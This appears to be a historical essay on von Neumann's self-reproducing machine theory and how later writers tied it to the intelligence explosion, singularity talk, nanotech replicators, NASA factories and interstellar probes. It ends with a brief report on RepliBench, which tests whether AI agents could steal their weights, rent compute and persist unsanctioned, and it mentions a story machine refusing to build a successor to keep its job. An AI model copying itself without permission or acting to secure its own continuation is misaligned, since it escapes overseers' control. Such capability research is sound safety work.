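Good doesn't discuss self-reproducing machines in any of the texts. He comes nearest in the 1959 lecture, in a conjecture about how the brain gets its wiring, where he imagines all the neurons of the cortex developing from a single cell through 32 rounds of division. The 1965 paper contains Bowden's joke about the usual method of constructing human brains. Good also uses the word "mutation" there, but he means small random changes in the strength of the connections between neurons.

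For the sentence that introduces the intelligence explosion, Good cites only his own 1951 review, 1959 lecture and 1962 essay. In the essay he cites the review and the lecture for the same idea. The citations end at the review, where Good says that the question of programming a machine to think had received attention from "Turing and others". The others could include von Neumann, but Good does not name them, and the question is not about machines that build machines.

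The 1965 paper lists more than a hundred references, and Good notes that the list covers only items mentioned in the text. Von Neumann's absence from it is therefore weak evidence that he had no influence on Good. Turing is also absent, although Good had worked with him and had opened an essay on the same subject three years earlier with Turing's article on thinking machines. Good could also have left out other people whose ideas he had absorbed.

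Good found it curious that people so seldom made the point about the explosion outside science fiction. He described a story, without giving its title or author, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself "out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment". John W. Campbell had already written about accelerating self-improvement in *The Machine* (1935), in which the inhabitants of a distant planet set a thinking machine the task of making a better one, and it improves itself faster and faster. Campbell published the story more than a decade before von Neumann lectured on self-reproduction, so people could imagine an intelligence explosion without von Neumann's theory. Whether Good read Campbell's story is unknown.

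### The statement that Good built on von Neumann

In *History of AI Risk Thought*, a reference article on the online forum LessWrong, pedrochaves credits Good with the term "intelligence explosion" and writes that "it can be said" that Good based his work on von Neumann's speculations about complexity, giving the dates 1948 and 1949. The article quotes nothing from Good and cites no letter or recollection. It is presented as a summary based on a series by Luke Muehlhauser, but this sentence has no reference. In the versions shown in the edit history, contributors correct spelling and grammar around the sentence but leave it unchanged and unsourced. In a chapter with Anna Salamon, Muehlhauser lists Turing, Good and von Neumann among earlier writers on the subject, without saying there who influenced whom (Muehlhauser and Salamon 2012).

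The two dates match von Neumann's Pasadena lecture and his Illinois lectures. Only the Pasadena lecture was in print by 1965, and there is no evidence that Good knew what von Neumann had said in Illinois, where he called synthesis "explosive". The book Good reviewed in 1951 also came from lectures at the University of Illinois, but Hartree gave those, in 1948.

The best evidence that Good drew on von Neumann is the phrase "critical size" in the 1959 lecture. Shannon's summary, which mentions von Neumann's critical size, appeared in 1958, the year Good spoke at IBM. Good certainly knew some of von Neumann's other work by then. He used "critical size" and "explosion" within two paragraphs of each other, in wording that strongly resembles von Neumann's Illinois lectures.

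Still, von Neumann uses the phrase for the size above which a machine can build its equal or better, while Good uses it for the size above which a mechanical brain becomes really useful. Both expressions were also common in talk about nuclear chain reactions, and Good had a closer source for them. In the 1950 article that Good cites in his essay, Turing compared minds to atomic piles, in which a disturbance dies away below a critical size and keeps growing above it, and asked whether machines could behave the same way. Turing's comparison, like Good's, is about thinking, and it accounts for Good's wording at least as well as von Neumann's theory does, although Good doesn't say where the wording came from.

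Good's four texts therefore do not cite von Neumann's theory of self-reproduction, and they almost certainly do not allude to it. An allusion would need an idea distinctive to that theory, such as a constructor that works from a tape or a description that the machine both follows and copies, and Good uses neither. The claim that he drew on the theory came later. Influence through reading or conversation that Good never recorded is harder to rule out, and a letter or notebook could still establish it. Until someone produces one, the statement on LessWrong is a guess, whereas Good left evidence of Turing and science fiction as sources.

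## Claims that von Neumann foresaw the intelligence explosion

Some writers credit von Neumann with foreseeing the intelligence explosion, or nearly foreseeing it. Most of them cite his complexity threshold, above which machines can build others more complicated than themselves. Others rely on a remark about an approaching "singularity", which Ulam remembered from a conversation with him. Only the remark concerns speed, and it is not about machines that build machines.

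### McCulloch adds learning

Warren McCulloch, an American neurophysiologist, extended the threshold towards self-improvement as early as 1952. He was well placed to know the theory. In 1943 he and Walter Pitts had described networks of idealised neurons, which von Neumann later used as parts for his machines, and the volume that contains von Neumann's 1948 lecture also includes a paper by McCulloch.

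In *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*, McCulloch asked how machines could come to follow social rules that nobody had given them. His example is a machine built to seek out chess opponents and try to win. Its opponent stops playing whenever it makes an illegal move or too many losing ones, and from this it learns first the rules and then how to play well. McCulloch called such a machine "ethical", in contrast to a "moral" machine, which has the rules in its program, and a "virtuous" one, whose wiring permits only legal play.

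Near the end he discussed what he called von Neumann's "most fascinating proposal", naming both von Neumann and the symposium. He restated the threshold and fairly summarised the self-reproducing design, in which a generalised Turing machine works with an assembling machine and a tape duplicator.

McCulloch then added his own claim that because the machine is "inherently capable of learning", it could make others "better adapted to its environment", or machines that change as the environment changes. In von Neumann's lecture, the tape changes only when a designer or an accident changes it. McCulloch makes the machine the source of the improvement, which is a version of the claim that a machine can find a better description without outside help. He does not mention F, the part von Neumann added, which makes the offspring more complicated than its parent. Before he brings in learning, the only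 departures from exact copying he describes are simpler machines.

McCulloch thought Turing's machine could learn because its instructions and data share a tape that the outside world can also print on, so new facts can change what the machine does next. He called this a capacity for induction, meaning reasoning from particular cases to a general rule. Earlier in the paper, he had pointed out that most computers of the time took their program from one tape and kept their numbers in a separate store, so they worked on the numbers and never altered the program.

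The word "inherently" overstates the case, because a universal machine can run a program that learns nothing as well as one that learns. Somebody has to supply the learning method. McCulloch's chess player needs such a method, and it works by storing which conduct led to which result, keeping the internal states that led to success and disrupting those that led to failure. By an estimate he reported, it would also need to store about 10¹³ bits, and he said people were still trying to invent a suitable memory.

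Designing offspring is also harder to learn than chess. A chess player can lose a thousand games and start again each time, but a machine that tested changes to its own description by trial and error would have to build an offspring for every trial. Von Neumann had warned that most random changes to the essential components leave the machine or its descendants unable to reproduce. McCulloch does not explain how the machine would use what it has learned to change the marks on the tape.

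Von Neumann had a similar idea in the manuscript he began that autumn, in which a device alters the machine's description in response to stimuli. It is unknown whether either man got the idea from the other. McCulloch made his version public first, reading his paper in New York in September 1952. A journal printed it as *Toward some circuitry of ethical robots* (1956), ten years before von Neumann's manuscript appeared.

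McCulloch was not forecasting an intelligence explosion, though his sentence can sound like a forecast out of context. "Better adapted" means better suited to the surroundings, as a cactus is to a desert, and adaptation need not involve intelligence. A machine that changes with its environment is only keeping up, and there is no particular reason it would keep improving once the environment stopped changing. McCulloch applied the idea to the past, suggesting that human beings might be the product of robots made by simpler robots, "back to the primordial slime".

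His evidence for this was weak. Two colleagues, David Wheeler and Henry Quastler, had told him privately that specifying the self-reproducing machine takes about as much information as one full-sized protein molecule can carry, and he took such a molecule to be the smallest that could reproduce. The comparison is hard to reconcile with von Neumann's guess that the threshold lies in the millions of parts, because a protein of 1,000 amino acids, with 20 possibilities at each place, carries only about 4,300 bits. Biologists have since established that cells store hereditary information in DNA, not proteins.

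### What later writers credit him with

In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, posted on LessWrong under the name lukeprog (2012), Luke Muehlhauser compiled a timeline of new ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk from 1863 to 1993. He quoted both of von Neumann's threshold passages under the label "Precursor idea to intelligence explosion" and wrote that von Neumann "came very close to articulating" the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1949. He credited the idea itself to Good's 1959 lecture. The timeline has no entry for McCulloch.

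"Precursor" is fair if it means an earlier idea that shares a feature with a later one, since von Neumann and Good both describe machines that outdo their makers. The timeline offers no evidence that von Neumann's idea led to Good's, so the word would be unfair if it implied that. "Very close" is harder to defend, because a reader has to replace complexity with intelligence, change "can" to "will", add a rapid pace and have the machine design its successor to turn von Neumann's sentence into Good's.

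A reader commenting on *AI Risk & Opportunity* goes further and suggests that von Neumann may have been the first to talk explicitly about machines creating machines more intelligent than themselves. The reader refers to the 1948 lecture, but von Neumann used the terms "complication" and "higher entities" there. He may have meant intelligence, but he did not say so explicitly.

When another reader doubted that the timeline was worth the effort, Muehlhauser replied that such histories help people judge how often thinkers arrive independently at ideas like the intelligence explosion. These labels therefore matter, because counting von Neumann among those thinkers would make the idea look easier to reach than it was.

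Muehlhauser and Salamon were less careful in their chapter of the same year. They define an intelligence explosion as a chain of events in which human-level AI leads, "fairly rapidly", to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. They ask how likely this is and what the consequences will be, and list von Neumann's 1966 book among works that have discussed these questions. But in the lecture that contains the threshold, von Neumann gives no probability for such an event and does not consider what it would mean for people. The error is small, since a list of names in brackets is only a loose pointer to earlier literature, but a reader who trusts the citation will expect a discussion that the lecture does not contain.

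The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2015) makes the boldest attribution, in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. He begins with Turing's 1950 proposal to write a program like a child's mind and educate it. He writes that this approach "was echoed by" Good, von Neumann and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who he says all published on it in 1966, and then quotes each in turn.

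The coincidence that Yampolskiy finds interesting comes from the publication date of a posthumous book. The book appeared in 1966, nine years after von Neumann's death, but the sentence comes from a lecture he gave in December 1949. He therefore cannot have been echoing Turing's 1950 article, and the lecture also predates Good's 1965 paper.

Von Neumann's approach differed from Turing's. According to the computer scientist Heinz Muehlenbein, von Neumann doubted that learning from a teacher would produce artificial intelligence, and worked on complication and self-reproduction instead. *The New Machine*, a study of ideas about machines in 1948, similarly contrasts Turing's goal of an intelligent machine with von Neumann's goal of one that could reproduce with its complexity intact or increased.

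The quotations themselves are also less alike than they look side by side. McCulloch's sentence is added here for comparison:

| | What improves | How certain it is | How fast it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, 1949 | Complexity and "potentialities" | It "can" happen, "if properly arranged" | Not stated |
| McCulloch, 1952 | Adaptation to the environment | It "could" happen | Not stated |
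| Good, 1965 | Intelligence | "Unquestionably" | An "explosion" that leaves people far behind |
| Minsky, 1966 | The program and its model of itself | It "will begin" once programs can genuinely improve themselves | "Rapid" |

Good and Minsky do make the same kind of prediction. Minsky writes of a "threshold", which may be why von Neumann's sentence seems similar to his. But Minsky's threshold is the point at which programs become able to improve themselves, while von Neumann's is the size at which a machine can build its equal.

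Yampolskiy needs three inferences to count von Neumann as a third prophet: from complexity to intelligence, from what is possible to what will happen, and from a rise to an accelerating rise. Muehlhauser and Salamon need much the same three, because they treat the explosion as an event with a likelihood and a speed. Muehlhauser says only that von Neumann came "very close", so his claim depends mainly on the inference from complexity to intelligence.

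### From complexity to intelligence

There is more support for this inference than the table shows. Two pages before the "explosive" sentence, von Neumann explains complication as "the potentiality to do things". A machine of "higher potentialities" would then be one that can do more difficult things, and thinking is an obvious candidate.

Von Neumann had also spent much of the previous lecture on the brain, partly to explain how a nervous system could be so much larger than any computer and still work. If a single failed element brought down the whole system, a brain with 10¹⁰ neurons, each active ten times a second, could last 60 years (about 2 × 10⁹ seconds) only if it made no more than about one error in 2 × 10²⁰ activations. A computer with 5,000 vacuum tubes, each active 100,000 times a second, could run for about seven hours with one error in 10¹³ activations. He thought that tubes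 were not even that reliable and that neurons probably weren't either.

Von Neumann concluded that organisms must deal with errors in another way. The system detects a fault and determines whether it matters. If it does, the system works around the damaged region and tries to correct the fault later. He said this probably requires an ability to "watch itself and reorganize itself". That sounds much like self-improvement to a reader who knows the later literature.

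*From Idea to Reality* gives this reading some support. It describes von Neumann's eventual aim as machines that could solve difficult problems, and such machines are at least closely related to intelligent ones.

The lecture can nevertheless be read more narrowly. On the page before the "explosive" sentence, von Neumann says that "complication, or productive potentiality in an organization" seems to decline when one machine builds another. Productive potentiality is the power to make things, so "higher potentialities" may mean only that each machine can build something more elaborate than its maker could. The reorganising that he admired in organisms is repair, which keeps an animal alive despite its faults but does not make it more intelligent. He said that existing machines could not do this at all.

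More complexity could even make it harder for a machine to become more intelligent. Yampolskiy himself suggests that understanding a system may take more intelligence than the system has, just as a squirrel cannot understand its own brain. A machine that can at first analyse itself completely might lose that ability as it grows. He calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the fictional baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Von Neumann's constructor avoids the problem because it never has to understand its tape, but a machine that designs its own improvements cannot avoid it so easily.

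Yampolskiy also calls it an open problem whether any system can intentionally invent "a more capable and so a more complex system". He infers greater complexity from greater capability, but the claim that von Neumann foresaw the intelligence explosion requires the reverse inference. Even if every more capable machine were more complex, many machines could be more complex without being more capable.

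### From possible to expected

Von Neumann said that explosive synthesis can happen if somebody arranges it properly. Those who say he foresaw the intelligence explosion could argue that he believed it had already happened in the evolution of life, and so would have expected it again once machines passed the threshold. But evolution had an enormous amount of time and a population of organisms competing to leave offspring, and he did not claim that engineers were about to give machines anything similar.

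In his remarks about future machines, von Neumann described obstacles. He suspected that engineers were near the limits of what they could build without new theory, and he also saw a practical problem with materials. A damaged membrane in an organism rebuilds itself, he said, whereas a vacuum tube with a short circuit stays broken. Placing the parts of a tube a millimeter apart was already a great mechanical achievement, and he did not expect engineers to shrink the spacing by large factors.

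Transistors and integrated circuits made that last expectation obsolete, but it is still good evidence of what von Neumann believed in 1949. If he had expected machines to produce ever better machines, he would probably not have treated the spacing inside a vacuum tube as a lasting barrier, or would at least have mentioned that the machines might find a way around it.

### From rising to accelerating

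Von Neumann explained the word "explosive" as soon as he used it, and his explanation covers only the rise in complexity from one machine to the next, not how fast it happens. The word is still the best reason to read the sentence as a claim about speed. He had worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and he may well have borrowed the image from that work, since a mass of fissile material above its critical size can explode in a tiny fraction of a second.

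A rise of that kind can slow down. Suppose that a constructor takes one minute to fetch and attach each part, and that somebody keeps supplying descriptions with 500 more parts than the last. Starting from a constructor of 1,000 parts:

| Parts in the new machine | Hours to build it | Parts gained per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 25 | 20 |
| 2,000 | 33 | 15 |
| 2,500 | 42 | 12 |
| 3,000 | 50 | 10 |

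Every machine is more complicated than its maker, as von Neumann's sentence requires, yet the rate of growth has halved by the fourth machine. Copying the longer tapes would slow growth further. Growth speeds up only if the new parts help the machine build faster, or each new design adds much more than the one before. Von Neumann's sentence doesn't require either condition, though a designer could perhaps arrange one of them.

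Someone who grants all three inferences must still explain who or what writes the descriptions. McCulloch's answer was a machine that learns, although he did not work it out. Muehlhauser and Yampolskiy quote von Neumann's sentence without offering an answer, and both end the quotation just before he warns that all this will remain vague until somebody defines complication correctly.

### The remark about a singularity

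The second piece of evidence, unrelated to the Illinois lectures, is a conversation with von Neumann that Ulam recalled in 1958, the year after von Neumann's death. They discussed the ever-accelerating progress of technology and the changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that this progress "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

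*Technological Singularity*, by the mathematician and science-fiction author Vinge (1993), made the recollection famous. Vinge used "the Singularity" for the moment when technology creates greater-than-human intelligence, which he expected within thirty years. He counted von Neumann among the very few people in the 1950s who had seen something of the kind coming, but added that von Neumann appeared to be thinking of "normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect". Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity, and he drew on Good, not von Neumann, for the idea of a runaway increase in intelligence.

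Vinge's qualification seems right. He also writes that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", but the term comes from Ulam's summary of a conversation with von Neumann. It is unclear from that summary which of them used the term first, or whether von Neumann used it at all.

Both men were mathematicians, and "essential singularity" is a technical term in their field. The function 1/*x* has an ordinary singularity at zero, because its size grows without limit as *x* approaches zero from either side. The function e^(1/*x*) has an essential singularity there. It grows without limit as *x* approaches zero from above but shrinks towards zero as *x* approaches from below, and if *x* can be a complex number, then near zero the function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. If "essential" was meant in this technical sense, it suggests a point near which prediction fails more than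 a point at which progress becomes infinitely fast, which would suit the rest of the sentence. The word may also have been a passing joke, or may simply have meant "important".

An essay von Neumann published in 1955 on the dangers of new technology fits Vinge's reading. An introduction to it on the Effective Altruism Forum, headed *Can we survive technology*, lists nuclear power, increased automation and weather control among the essay's topics. Automation is the closest of these to thinking machines, but the list as a whole suggests that von Neumann was worried about the power of technology in general. This evidence is indirect, because Vinge quotes the recollection without a date for the conversation.

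Later accounts have tended to drop Vinge's caution. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden 2023), a history of research on existential risk from AI, states that von Neumann first used the term "singularity" in the 1950s, for a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes incomprehensibly rapid. It omits that Ulam reported the remark, and it turns "the appearance of approaching" a singularity into a definition. It does, however, credit the intelligence explosion to Good and treats the singularity only as a related notion.

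In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the futurist Ray Kurzweil quotes von Neumann's remark early on as a recognition that progress accelerates. Much later, he presents the universal constructor from von Neumann's automata theory as one of the foundations of nanotechnology. Kurzweil takes the acceleration to be exponential, meaning that a quantity multiplies by a constant factor in each period. The remark does not specify an exponential curve, and such a curve is finite at every date, so it never reaches a singularity in the mathematical sense.

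None of these authors explicitly merges the remark with the theory. Muehlhauser and Yampolskiy quote the threshold, Vinge and Burden use the remark, and Kurzweil keeps the two separate. But a reader who finds both attributed to von Neumann could easily combine them into the idea of machines that build better machines at an ever-accelerating pace, which is very nearly Good's idea. Ulam had suggested the grid on which von Neumann designed his self-reproducing machine, so he was better placed than almost anyone to make that connection, but he wrote only about technology and human life in the passage that Vinge quotes.

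## Exponential copying, from Drexler's replicators to AI agents

A population of machines can grow exponentially even if no machine improves on its parent. If every machine builds one copy of itself per cycle and keeps working, one machine becomes two after one cycle, four after two and 2ⁿ after *n*. Ten cycles give about a thousand machines and twenty give about a million, even though each machine takes as long to build a copy as the first one did.

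Growth of this kind is exponential, so more machines appear each hour than in the hour before. Only the total number of machines accelerates, though this can look like the acceleration in Good's intelligence explosion. Of the four claims, exponential copying requires only the one that a machine can copy itself.

People made this argument long before von Neumann. *An Afterword to Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor, 2023) describes the plans of John Adolphus Etzler, a German-born inventor who promised in 1833 that machines could abolish work within ten years. Etzler's machines would make more machines, along with the moulds for casting their products, and he based his financial forecasts on a tenfold increase every year. At that rate, one machine becomes ten billion in ten years. Taylor points out that Etzler gave little thought to where the raw materials would keep coming from, and later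 versions of the argument have had the same problem.

### A replicator in a bottle

The best-known version is in *Engines of Creation* (1986), by the American engineer K. Eric Drexler. He proposed programmable devices, which he called assemblers, that would build things by placing molecules one at a time. An assembler system that can also build a copy of itself is a replicator.

Drexler estimated how fast a replicator might copy itself, in a passage that Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle reprint in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), a survey of the field. He put the parts of a replicator at less than 150 million atoms and rounded this up to a billion to be safe. At a million atoms per second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, roughly as long as a bacterium takes under good conditions. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, one replicator would have become 2³⁶,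 or about 69 billion.

The numbers soon become absurd. The masses in this table assume that every atom weighs as much as a carbon atom:

| Time | Doublings | Replicators | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 69 billion | 1.4 milligrams |
| 18 hours | 66 | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 tonnes |
| 38 hours | 138 | 3 × 10⁴¹ | More than the Earth |

Drexler worked out these consequences himself, and added that the bottle of chemicals would run dry long before then. He was illustrating what doubling does if nothing stops it, so the example depends on what would stop the doubling and when.

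To keep doubling, the replicators need materials at an ever-increasing rate, and those materials have to reach every one of them. In a growing clump, the replicators in the middle would soon be cut off from fresh chemicals, and only those near the surface could keep copying. If the surface moves outwards at a steady speed, the volume grows with the cube of time, which is far slower than doubling every 17 minutes.

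Energy and heat are just as much of a problem. Suppose each atom releases one electronvolt of heat as it is put in place, a typical amount for a chemical reaction. After 18 hours the 1.5 tonnes of replicators would be giving off about 12 megawatts, enough to bring a tonne of water from room temperature to boiling in half a minute. They would have to get rid of that heat or work more slowly.

Even rare copying errors can greatly slow a replicator population's growth. Suppose that a replicator misplaces one atom in a billion and that a single misplaced atom makes the copy useless. Each copy has a billion atoms, so only about 37 percent of copies would work. The working population would then grow by a factor of 1.37 per cycle instead of 2, reaching about 79,000 after ten hours instead of 69 billion. A sensible design would tolerate some misplaced atoms, but someone would have to develop it.

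Von Neumann's theory is no help with any of this, because he set aside supplies, fuel and repair.

Drexler cites von Neumann at the start of his chapter on replicators. He writes that von Neumann outlined the principles of self-replicating machines in 1951, that scientists have generally accepted since then that such machines are possible, and that biologists have found cells working on the same principles. This is a fair and modest use of the theory, which supports the claim that a machine can copy itself. The figure of 1,000 seconds comes entirely from Drexler's guesses about the number of atoms and the speed of the arm.

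The simplest kind of molecular replicator also resembles von Neumann's machine in design. Each unit draws on its surroundings to build an identical unit, and both can then do so again. Freitas and Merkle call this the arrangement "most faithful to von Neumann's original kinematic concept", his version with floating parts.

### A factory on the Moon

Drexler opens the same chapter with a NASA scientist's forecast, broadcast in 1981, that engineers would be able to build self-replicating robots within twenty years. By then, NASA had studied the idea more seriously than anyone else.

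NASA's interest in self-copying factories began with a calculation at a workshop in June 1979. A working group was considering how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon from 100 tons of machinery. According to Freitas and Merkle, the group calculated that an ordinary factory would need 6,000 years, while one that could copy itself would need less than 20.

The difference comes from the growing number of factories, since none of them works any faster than the original. A factory that makes a million tons of cells in 6,000 years makes about 167 tons a year. If it instead spends its first 13 years building one copy a year, and the copies do the same, there will be 8,192 factories, which can together make nearly 1.4 million tons of cells in the fourteenth year.

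Robert Frosch, the head of NASA, took up the idea in a speech that September. He said that theorems proving such machines possible had existed for over 15 years, and that engineers could develop one in a decade or so. He did not name von Neumann in that sentence, but he was clearly alluding to him. He also relied too heavily on the theorems, because von Neumann's proof for his grid does not establish whether a machine can make motors and computer chips out of lunar soil.

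Frosch had to argue for the idea within his own agency. The leaders of a ten-week study in the summer of 1980 had informally decided to avoid fully self-replicating systems, which were controversial. Frosch joined the discussions in the third week and insisted that somebody examine such systems. Four participants then left their team to form a new one. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) published the results in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*.

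The team proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon, which would use local materials and take about a year to produce its own mass in new machinery. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe how one version would grow. Paving robots melt the soil into slabs of basalt for a floor. Mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory and haul the soil to a chemical plant, which extracts the useful elements. Other sections turn these into parts and assemble the parts into machines, and the factory spreads outwards over the pit as the robots fill it in.

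All this equipment stands in for von Neumann's reservoir. Freitas and Gilbreath observe that his machine is given its parts, which are already fairly elaborate. A real factory faces the problem of closure, which is whether it can make every material, part and tool it uses. Small gaps in closure add up quickly. If a 100-ton factory could make all but four tons of a new one, the 8,191 copies in the example above would need more than 32,000 tons of supplies from Earth.

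The team planned to close the gap in stages. In the first demonstration, a computer with robot arms would assemble another computer and another set of arms from circuit cards and ready-made joints. This was much simpler than a lunar factory, and it came close to the case von Neumann had warned about, in which the parts are so large that assembling them proves little. The team's example of a trivial case was a robot that reproduces by putting a fuse into another robot. Later stages would use smaller parts, and then add machines to make the parts.

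Freitas and Gilbreath write that successive factories "need not be exact copies", but they leave the improvement to "remote design and control", which means that people would send new plans. They also ask whether a line of machines could become more efficient or more capable without such help, and say that von Neumann largely did not address the question. Freitas and Zachary describe a factory that undergoes "growth", which they define as an increase in mass. They distinguish this from "replication", which means making a physical copy, and "evolution", which means an increase in the complexity of a machine's structure or function.

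Some people around the project discussed self-reinforcing improvement. Freitas and Zachary expected that using robots to make robots would lower their price, which would raise demand and lead to more automation and still cheaper robots. Charles Rosen, a roboticist who heard about the team's work in 1981, compared it to early lathes that made parts for better lathes. Lathes did improve that way, but machinists worked out how to design better ones. Neither example requires a machine that can copy itself completely.

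NASA never funded the plan, which Frosch had expected to take about a decade. Freitas and Merkle blame new leadership at the agency and probably institutional resistance, though they are not neutral observers, since Freitas belonged to the team. The later engineering paper *Are self replicating machines feasible* traces the concept to von Neumann and concludes that physical machines of this kind are "within reach", based on preliminary work on printing motors and electronics from lunar materials.

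### Probes between the stars

In 1980, the year of the NASA study, the physicist Frank Tipler used self-reproducing machines to argue that no other intelligent life exists in the galaxy. In *Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist*, he imagines a space probe that reaches a star, builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on to other stars. A civilisation that launched one could explore the whole galaxy in less than 300 million years, a short time compared with the galaxy's age. No such probe is here, so Tipler concluded that nobody has launched one.

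Tipler relies on von Neumann's theory for the probe's ability to copy itself, and calls the probe a von Neumann machine. He needs the copying because no civilisation could build a separate probe for each of a hundred billion stars, whereas thirty-seven doublings would produce enough. The probe must also have roughly human intelligence to cope with whatever it finds, but Tipler bases that on his expectations about computers, and the probe doesn't become more intelligent as it travels.

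Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983) that probes whose number kept doubling would eventually consume the galaxy, so any prudent civilisation would refuse to build them. Tipler could answer that one imprudent civilisation is enough. Sagan and Newman's assumption of continued doubling also has the same weakness as the bottle example, because probes can find fresh material only at the edge of the region they have reached, and that edge cannot move faster than light.

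The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this limit into account in *Superintelligence* (2014) when he calculates how much a technologically mature civilisation could eventually obtain. He estimates that "von Neumann probes" travelling at half the speed of light could reach about 6 × 10¹⁸ stars before the expansion of the universe puts the rest out of reach, or about 2 × 10²⁰ at 99 percent. His argument that machine intelligence might rise very fast is in another chapter and concerns how much effort goes into improving a system and how well the system responds. A superintelligence might build the probes, but they play no part in his account of how it becomes superintelligent.

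### One danger in three technologies

Replicators entered public debate in April 2000, when *Wired* published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics more than nuclear weapons. A bomb explodes once, he wrote, but engineered organisms, tiny machines and robots can copy themselves and get out of control. He suggested giving up some lines of research.

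For nanotechnology, Joy drew on *Engines of Creation*, where Drexler warned that replicators able to live on ordinary matter could turn the living world into copies of themselves, a disaster known as "gray goo".

Joy was right that copying changes the scale of an accident, because the damage no longer depends on how much anyone released. But grouping the three technologies together hides how much they differ in their ability to reproduce. Engineered organisms inherit working machinery for reproduction from their ancestors, and they can feed on their surroundings. When Joy wrote, nobody had built a robot or a nanomachine that could reproduce or feed itself in this way. Joy also expected robots to become more intelligent than people, but the ability to copy themselves is no reason to expect that.

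By then Drexler had changed his mind about what a useful system would look like. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argue that a productive nanofactory need not contain any free-living replicator. The machines inside can be fixed in place, depend on prepared chemicals not found in nature, and have no capacity for gradual mutation. They would make products under outside control, as other factory machines do. Phoenix and Drexler recommend prohibiting anything that resembles a dangerous replicator, but they think such a replicator would be hard to build and of little use to anyone, and they worry more about new weapons.

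A nanofactory of this kind builds in stages. Small devices make blocks, larger devices join the blocks into bigger ones, and so on up to the finished product. In a passage from *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler estimates that if each stage combines a thousand pieces, building a car from molecules would take only ten stages. Foresight, an organisation that promotes nanotechnology, says such a factory could fit on a desk and make complex products in hours or days.

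The proposal still involves exponential growth. Somebody has to get from one assembler to the trillions inside a factory, which Foresight calls a "bootstrapping process", and a factory can also make parts for another factory. Phoenix and Drexler show, if their engineering is right, that a growing industry doesn't need individual machines that can survive and multiply on their own. This answers Joy's fear of an accident better than his fear of misuse, because someone who wanted a dangerous replicator could ignore the recommendation.

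### Faster design without replicators

*Engines of Creation* also has a chapter on thinking machines, which makes a different argument. Drexler expected computers to take over more and more engineering design. Automated designers would then help produce better computers and better design software, which would speed up the next round of design. Unlike the argument from exponential copying, this one assumes that a machine can find the description of a better machine and that each gain helps with the next.

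Drexler's main example is EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that worked with rules of thumb and could revise them. In 1981 it helped design a fleet that beat those of all the human entrants in a national tournament of a space-war game. EURISKO ran on ordinary computers and built nothing physical. Drexler took it as a sign that programs could be inventive, which seems reasonable. But Lenat gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for the victory, and the possible fleets in a wargame with fixed rules are far easier to search than the possible designs for a computer.

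In Drexler's argument, molecular technology would make the designers faster. Signals travel far more quickly through wires than through nerves, and Drexler thought that assemblers could build hardware that worked like a brain but about a million times faster. At that speed, a year of thinking would take half a minute, though testing a design in the physical world might still take as long as ever. Assemblers matter here only because they could build this hardware, and replicators only because they would make assemblers plentiful and cheap. The argument would work equally well if chip factories supplied fast enough computers.

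So the case for accelerating design does not depend on replicators, or on von Neumann, whose principles Drexler had cited for copying. His later work moves further from the idea of a machine that reproduces or rebuilds itself. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes many specialised AI services that automate parts of AI research, with no single system that improves itself. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* reports that his writing persuaded its author that recursive improvement of AI is much closer to inevitable than recursive self-improvement.

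### Programs that copy themselves

Software is easy to copy because a program is already a description, like the tape in von Neumann's theory, and any computer can duplicate it in moments and then run the duplicate. Freitas and Zachary noted in 1981 that people had written self-replicating programs in many programming languages.

One kind of self-copying program does use von Neumann's idea: a program that must print its own complete text without reading the file that contains it. Such a program usually includes a passage that describes the rest of the program and uses that passage twice, first as instructions for printing the rest and then as text to print unchanged. Von Neumann's machine uses its tape in the same two ways. A program with access to its own file doesn't need this trick, because it can have the computer copy the file.

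Either way, the program builds no hardware, unlike von Neumann's constructor. Each running copy needs a factory-made computer, or a share of one. If each copy of an AI system occupied eight specialised chips, 36 doublings from a single copy would require about 550 billion chips, far more than exist. The copies could take turns on fewer chips, but each would then run more slowly. Once the available computers are full, the population can grow only as fast as people build more computers or the copies take them from other users.

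Joy thought copying within computer networks was a comparatively small danger, because at worst it disabled machines or brought down a network. That fairly described the viruses and worms of 2000. But a copy of a capable AI system could do much more, because it could continue whatever work the original was doing.

Copying may also contribute to self-improvement by supplying labour. A thousand copies of an AI researcher could try a thousand ideas at once, and might find a better design sooner than one could. Besides the number of copies, the speedup would depend on how often they duplicate each other's work, how many experiments they have the computers to run, and how hard the next improvement is to find.

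### What tests of AI agents have found

Researchers have begun to measure whether AI agents, language models that can use software tools to carry out tasks, could copy themselves without permission. An agent would need to obtain its own model's weights, the numbers learned in training. It would also need to acquire computers, with money or by other means, set itself up on them, and keep running there.

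Sid Black and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute built a set of tests around these four abilities. In *RepliBench* (2025), they tested five models on 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model succeeded on more than half the tasks in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 of the 20 when only the hardest versions were counted. Models could rent computers and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but they had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

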